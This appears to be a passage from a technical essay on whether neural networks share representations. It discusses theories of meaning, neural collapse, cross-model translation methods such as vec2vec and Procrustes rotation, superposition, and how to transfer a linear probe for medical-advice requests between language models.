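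Causal theories also face an objection that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet they seem to differ in meaning. But the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a reason to think that internal relations alone cannot determine meaning. He imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves exactly like water but has a different chemical composition. Two people with identical internal states, one on Earth and one on that planet, would mean different liquids by "water", and comparing their brains could not reveal the difference.

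### Is collapse a loss of meaning?

The argument that collapse erases meaning is strongest if understanding a concept includes knowing how it relates to others. Someone who could name dogs and cats but found them no more alike than dogs and trucks would understand both words poorly. The red star example shows that losing these relations also limits what a network can recognize, since a network with equally spaced combinations of color and shape has no simple way to recognize red in a shape that was missing when it learned the color. But if earlier layers preserve the similarities, the network as a whole may still have this understanding after its last layer has collapsed.

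Others can see collapse within a category as useful abstraction. A concept of dogs has to apply to both a poodle and a greyhound, so ignoring their differences is part of having the concept. Papyan and colleagues found that classifiers became more accurate on new images as this collapse progressed, which suggests that the lost differences were often irrelevant to the task.

Fodor and Lepore's criticism of state-space semantics supports this position. They argue that people can understand new phrases made from familiar words only if "brown" means exactly the same thing in "brown dog" and "brown cat", not just something similar. A code that gives every brown thing the same state for its color would meet this requirement, but a code that gives each object a slightly different state would not.

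Whether collapse produces such reusable parts depends on the labels. In the language of colored shapes, each label combined a color and a shape, so the collapsed code had one state for red circles and another for red squares, but none for red in general. A network trained to name color and shape separately could collapse each attribute on its own and keep a common state for red. Collapse can also remove distinctions that a later task needs. If the only labels are "animal" and "vehicle", a fully collapsed layer no longer distinguishes greyhounds from other animals.

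A third view, associated with Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, places meaning in public use. People learn words and correct one another without seeing anyone's internal states. In an example from Goldstone and Rogosky, John believes that mushrooms grow from seeds and Joan knows that they grow from spores. They can still shop for mushrooms together, and if John picks up a turnip by mistake, Joan can correct him. They share a practice, which their internal codes may support in different ways. On this view, a code can collapse as long as it keeps a separate state for every distinction that its users need to make.

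However, a narrow practice does not settle what a symbol means. In the referential games, where the agents' symbols also worked on random noise, a symbol for the photograph of a beaver could have meant "beaver", "the browner image" or something no human word expresses. If the agents also had to find beavers in new scenes and answer questions about what beavers eat, far fewer interpretations would fit their use of the symbol.

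## What tests give stronger evidence of shared structure?

A more demanding test rules out more explanations of why two models agree. An agreement score describes only the inputs used to compute it, whereas translation between models requires a prediction about new ones. Researchers fit a map from one model's representations to the other's on some inputs. They then apply the map to the first model's representation of a new input and check whether the result matches the second model's representation of that input.

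The six inputs in two groups show how much stricter this test can be. The best linear map from model A to model B explains 99.9 percent of the variance. But if we translate each input with that map and look for the nearest value in model B, only a and d are matched correctly. The translated b is nearest to c, and the translated c is nearest to b. The top-1 accuracy, which is the share of inputs matched correctly, is 2 out of 6.

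Top-1 accuracy also exposes collapse. If two fully collapsed classifiers divide 1,000 images evenly among ten labels, a linear map between them fits perfectly, but its top-1 accuracy is only 1 percent because each translated image is equally close to 100 candidates.

The difficulty of the test depends on the new inputs. If they come from the same collection as the inputs used to fit the translation, crude properties may be enough to pass the test, as the shuffled toy photographs in Social-JEPA showed. New categories, new sources or another kind of data are harder to translate.

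### One rotation for images and captions

In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) fitted a map on images and tested it on text. Each model they used has one encoder for images and another for text, and is trained to give a photograph and its caption a high cosine similarity. They compared two versions of CLIP trained on different data, and compared CLIP with two similar models, SigLIP and FLAVA.

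For each pair of models, they gave both image encoders the same photographs, subtracted each encoder's average vector, and found the orthogonal matrix $Q$ that best mapped one set of vectors onto the other. This is the fit used in Procrustes distance. They then applied $Q$ to the vectors for captions, which they had not used in the fit. This could have failed, because photographs and captions occupy separate regions in these models, and many maps that agree on the photographs would send the caption vectors to different places.

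On photographs of 37 kinds of pets, the average cosine between a translated photograph and its target rose from near 0 to between 0.8 and 0.9. The same $Q$ also moved captions close to their targets. Photographs of 10 to 15 of the kinds were enough to fit a map that worked on the others. A map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, a collection of varied objects, although Gupta and colleagues recomputed the averages for it.

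An unrestricted linear map and a small neural network both fitted the photographs more closely than the rotation did, but translated the captions worse. A flexible map can use quirks of the data it was fitted to, so a better fit on one kind of input may mean less shared structure elsewhere.

A theorem suggests why a rotation might work. Let $f(x)$ and $\tilde f(x)$ be the two models' vectors for a photograph, and let the columns of $G$ and $\tilde G$ be their vectors for a few reference captions. If both models give every photograph the same inner products with these captions, then

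$$G^{\top} f(x) = \tilde G^{\top} \tilde f(x), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde f(x) = A f(x), \quad A = \tilde G^{-\top} G^{\top}$$

This is the same step as in the identifiability theorem, with captions in place of outputs. All the vectors have length one, so $A$ cannot change the length of any photograph's vector. If the photographs are varied enough, $A$ must be a rotation or reflection, and it must also map one model's caption vectors to the other's. In 512 dimensions, this requires at least $512 \times 513/2 = 131{,}328$ photographs. The pet collection has only 2,944 for training, so the theorem makes a rotation plausible but does not guarantee one on these data.

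The cosines probably overstate how well the translation worked. After rotating a vector, Gupta and colleagues added the target model's average. All the pet captions follow one template, "a photo of a {class}, a type of pet", so they may lie near their average, and even a wrong caption would then have a high cosine. Translated captions and photographs still matched the correct class, which is better evidence, and leaving out the averages hardly changed this result.

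Gupta and colleagues mostly tested classes and did not train probes to check whether finer attributes remain readable after translation. A cosine of 0.85 is an angle of 32 degrees, which may be larger than the angle between the embeddings of two cat photographs. All the models learned to match images with text, so the result does not show that a vision model and a language model trained separately would differ only by a rotation.

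### Matching words to images without pairs

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, did compare separately trained vision and language models, and they used no pairs at all. For each of ten classes, such as cats and airplanes, they averaged a vision model's vectors over many images and a language model's vectors over several phrases containing the class name. They then searched for the pairing $\pi$ of images with names that minimizes

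$$\sum_{i,j} \big(D_X(i,j) - D_Y(\pi(i),\pi(j))\big)^2$$

where $D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances between classes in the two models. Goldstone and Rogosky solved a similar problem for simulated points. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible pairings, few enough for an exact search.

Random pairing gets one class in ten right, and most of the 32 vision models did better. DINOv2 was the best on average. With one language model it matched 80 percent of the classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and with another it matched all ten of the same classes in CINIC-10. But the results can be unstable. In one CIFAR-10 test, DINOv2's accuracy averaged 70 percent with a standard deviation of 24 points.

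Success rules out one kind of collapse, in which the classes are all equally far apart in either model. Every pairing would then have the same mismatch, and the search could do no better than chance. But the test is coarse, because averaging over a class removes the differences within it. It also requires someone to sort the images into classes. When Schnaus and colleagues used a clustering program to form the groups instead, the best combination of models labeled 51 percent of the images correctly and the worst 27 percent.

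Their larger tests are weaker evidence. They selected the subsets of 100-class collections on which the two models' distances agreed best under the true pairing, then tried to recover that pairing blindly. Accuracy was high for many subsets of fewer than 40 classes and fell as they added more. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 classes from 100, and even unrelated models would agree well on some of them. Repeating the selection with shuffled class names would show how much of the accuracy comes from selecting the subsets this way.

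Learning may not explain all of the agreement. Schnaus and colleagues found that agreement with a language model fell steadily as they shuffled more of the true image-text pairs, even when they replaced the vision model with a random network or raw pixels. They attribute this to similarities between pixels, which random networks largely preserve. Random networks and raw pixels agreed less with the language model than trained vision models did, but running the blind search on raw pixels would still be a useful control.

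### Translating text embeddings without pairs

In the word-matching test, each class had a counterpart in the other model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does without these counterparts. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate between two text-embedding models from a million vectors of each, computed from different passages.

Let $F_1$ translate from the first model to the second and $F_2$ translate back. Training combines four requirements.

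1. Translated vectors should look genuine. Another network learns to tell them from real ones, and the translator learns to prevent this.
2. Translating a vector there and back should return the original, so $\lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x \rVert^2$ should be small.
3. Passing a vector through the shared part of the translator and back into its own space should also return the original.
4. Translation should preserve the inner products between vectors.

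In one direction of translation, removing either the second or the fourth requirement lowered top-1 accuracy from 91 percent to zero.

Jha and colleagues tested their translation method, vec2vec, on five models, which gives 20 directions of translation, with 8,192 candidate passages at a time. In six directions, both models derived from BERT, and their vectors matched 99 to 100 percent of the time without translation, so these directions provide little evidence about the method. In the other 14, untranslated vectors almost never matched, while vec2vec's translations matched correctly 82 to 100 percent of the time.

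The table compares vec2vec with optimal transport, a family of methods that match two sets of vectors directly. Optimal transport had the advantage of receiving the same passages from both models.

| Translation | vec2vec, cosine | vec2vec, accuracy | Optimal transport, cosine | Optimal transport, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 95% | 0.85 | 0% |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 84% | 0.83 | 0% |
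| Stella to GTR | 0.82 | 100% | 0.70 | 0% |

When translating from GTR to E5, the two methods have the same average cosine, although one finds most passages and the other, optimal transport, finds almost none. Optimal transport translates a vector into a weighted average of the candidates, which can be fairly close to every candidate without identifying any of them. A cosine of 0.83 is therefore hard to interpret without the cosine for wrong pairs.

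Optimal transport only approximates the best matching, so its failure does not show that the distances differ. In a ten-class case, Schnaus and colleagues found that three approximate methods matched 19 to 38 percent of the classes, while the exact solution matched all ten.

The translators learned from questions and Wikipedia passages. On tweets, their accuracy among 800 candidates was 53 to 100 percent in the 14 informative directions. On 8,192 medical records it was only 1 to 60 percent. Medical records probably resemble one another more than encyclopedia passages do, so telling them apart requires finer detail. The original vectors contained that detail in at least one case, since untranslated E5 vectors found the right record in GTE 98 percent of the time. Translation with vec2vec lowered this to 60 percent. Even in the worst directions, some coarse information survived, because the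 correct record ranked around 1,000th to 1,400th on average, against about 4,096th by chance.

Translation to and from CLIP was correct between 0 and 72 percent of the time. Training was also unreliable. When Jha and colleagues trained between unrelated models 15 times, only three runs reached 80 percent accuracy in the allotted time. Their main results come from the best of several runs, and if they chose those runs by accuracy on known pairs, the selection used paired data. The method also needs many vectors. Accuracy in one direction was 81 percent with 50,000 vectors from the source model but 1 percent with 10,000. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same kind of alignment.

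Jha and colleagues regard their results as evidence for a strong Platonic hypothesis, that models with the same objective and modality converge on a universal space that can be learned without paired examples. The results do show that text-embedding models share enough structure to identify ordinary passages. But these models have similar objectives and may have been trained on overlapping text, and the weaker results on medical records make it unclear whether the models also agree on finer distinctions.

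### Shared features behind a low score

A low score or a failed translation does not prove that two models differ. When few features are active at once, a model can represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition. If at most $k$ of $n$ features are active, a later computation can recover them from a number of neurons roughly proportional to $k \ln(n/k)$. For 1,000 features with ten active, $k \ln(n/k)$ is only about 46.

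Two models may give the same features different overlaps. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write the activations as $y = Az$, where $z$ lists the strengths of the features and each column of $A$ is one feature's direction. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then with many inputs

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\langle G_a, G_b \rangle_F}{\lVert G_a \rVert_F \lVert G_b \rVert_F}, \qquad G = A^{\top} A$$

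Each entry of $G$ measures how much two features' directions overlap, so the score depends on these overlaps as well as on which features the models represent. If the directions are independent and random with Gaussian entries, and each model has $m$ neurons, the score is about $m/(m+n+1)$.

Two models that represent the same 1,000 features with 100 neurons each would therefore have a CKA of about 0.09, and a fitted linear map would explain only about 10 percent of the variance. Two models with 500 neurons each that share only half of their 1,000 features would have a CKA of about 0.17. The second pair scores higher, despite having less in common, because its models have more neurons per feature. Larger models may also have more neurons per feature, which could make them seem to converge.

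Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tried to separate the overlapping features with sparse autoencoders, treating each dictionary entry as a recovered feature. They first trained small networks, starting from different random weights, to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Matching neurons between two networks gave low scores because the networks had combined the features differently. For example, a neuron that responds to a single feature has a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, with a neuron that mixes that feature equally with two others. Matching the recovered features instead raised the score sharply for 16 and 32 neurons but lowered it for 8, perhaps because the 8-neuron networks had kept different features from one another.

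Results from image classifiers were mixed. For two training runs of a vision transformer, recovered features matched better than neurons at both layers tested. For ResNet-50, they matched better at a deep layer but worse at an intermediate one. When Longon and colleagues fitted linear maps, one model's recovered features usually predicted the other model's neurons better than the first model's neurons did. Predicting one model's recovered features from the other's usually worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons. The autoencoders' errors may explain this, and the autoencoders may also construct new features instead of recovering ones the network uses.

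Liu and colleagues report that, for pairs of pretrained vision models, recovered features usually predicted activations better than raw activations did. But they trained the autoencoders for both models together and rewarded each model's features for predicting the other model's activations, so some of the gain may come from that training.

The calculation with random directions is also a worst case. If two models differ by a rotation, $G$ is the same for both. The near-rotations that Gupta and colleagues found therefore suggest that the features in some models either overlap in similar ways or overlap little.

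### A sequence of tests

High agreement between models may be evidence for four claims: their representations are statistically related beyond chance, they agree on relations at a stated level of detail, they perform the same computation, and their representations share meaning. No single test covers all four. The tests below start with ones that need only recorded activations and end with one that changes the models' activity.

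| Test | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude collapse, using the spectrum, the effective dimension and the spread within labels | None by itself | Whether the remaining distinctions agree |
| Calibrate against random re-pairing, including any search over layers | Dependence beyond chance | Whether the agreement comes from learning or from crude features of the inputs |
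| Vary the grain, with larger test sets and comparisons within categories | Agreement on relations at each grain tested | Which properties of the inputs produce the agreement |
| Change one property of the inputs to one model | Agreement on relations that depend on that property | Whether either model uses the property, and whether the change altered anything else |
| Translate held-out cases from new categories or sources | Agreement on relations that extends to new inputs | Whether later layers use what the map carries across |
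| Intervene on the shared part in both models | The same computation, as far as it depends on that part | The rest of the computation, and what the shared part is about |

The second test needs a further control, such as untrained networks or raw inputs, to show how much agreement appears without learning. The fourth test uses a change in wording that leaves the property intact for comparison.

To run the intervention, researchers find a direction in the first model, translate it into the second, and move each model's activations along its own version. If both models use the shared part in the same way, their outputs should change in the same way, and random directions of equal length should have much less effect. Model stitching can't replace this test, because a stitch can connect a network to random clusters. Cárdenas Piepereit's transfers between language models came closer to this test,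 but they moved whole states instead of one identified part.

Two models may share structure even when a test fails to find it. If they pass the collapse test but their neurons barely agree, one can repeat the comparison on recovered features before concluding that the models differ. A translation between models may also fail because the map is too simple or the search stopped too early. Training a new map between two copies of one model, with the neurons of one copy mixed at random, would show whether the method can find a match that is known to exist.

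Even if two models passed all of these tests, that would not establish shared meaning under every theory of meaning. Under theories based on use, matching effects in many tasks would be strong evidence. Under causal theories, researchers would also have to show that the same things in the world produce the matching states, including in unusual cases such as a horse seen in poor light.

### Reusing a probe on another language model

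Suppose an engineer has trained a linear probe on language model A to flag messages that ask for medical advice. The probe flags a message if $w \cdot x > b$, where $x$ is model A's representation of the message. The engineer wants to use the probe on model B, which has a CKA of 0.99 with model A on a large set of messages.

CKA does not say where to find the concept in model B. It is the same after any rotation, so even at a CKA of 1 the old weights could point in an irrelevant direction. The engineer needs a map from model B to model A. If $x \approx My + c$, where $y$ is model B's representation, the translated probe is

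$$(M^{\top} w) \cdot y > b - w \cdot c$$

Even the best linear map between two models may not transfer a particular concept. Suppose models A and B each have 100 uncorrelated directions with equal variance and share 99 of them. CKA is 0.99, a fitted map explains 99 percent of the variance, and each model's effective dimension is 100, so there is no sign of collapse. Yet if a probe trained on model A reads the one unshared direction, it performs at chance when applied to model B through the map.

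The first check is therefore whether model B separates the two kinds of message at all. The engineer can run labeled messages through model B, find the direction that best separates the two kinds, and compare the distance between their average activations along that direction with the spread around each average. The activations must come from the layer and text position that the translated probe will use.

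The next check is whether the probe detects requests for medical advice or just the topic of health. If most of the test messages that ask for medical advice are about health and most of the others are about sport, a probe that detects only the topic would pass. The correctness probe that Usama and Chang transferred between models may have had a similar flaw. The engineer should compare messages on the same topic, such as "How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "How much ibuprofen did the factory ship?" The probe's result on model B should change when only the request changes, but not when the same request is rephrased.

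The engineer should then fit the map on messages from some sources and test the probe on messages from others, including the kind it will be used on. Relying on general text is risky, given the drop that Jha and colleagues found on medical records. Comparing a rotation with a more flexible map is also useful, because the map that fits better may transfer worse. A map fitted to randomly re-paired messages gives a floor for the probe's accuracy, and a probe trained directly on model B gives a realistic target.

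The probe's threshold needs a separate check, because a shift in the average representation can change the number of false alarms even if the probe ranks messages well. If 10 in 10,000 messages ask for medical advice, a probe that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest produces 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If a shift raised the false-alarm rate to 3 percent, there would be about 300 false alarms.

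These checks may be enough for sorting messages. If the engineer wants to claim that model B itself treats a message as a request for medical advice, the probe must also pass an intervention test. Moving model B's activations along the translated direction should change how closely its answers resemble answers to such requests, and moving them along random directions should not.

Running the original messages through model B and training a new probe is often simpler than translation, because the labels describe the messages and can be reused. Translation is most useful when the original messages are lost or private, but then the engineer needs some new labeled messages to test the result.
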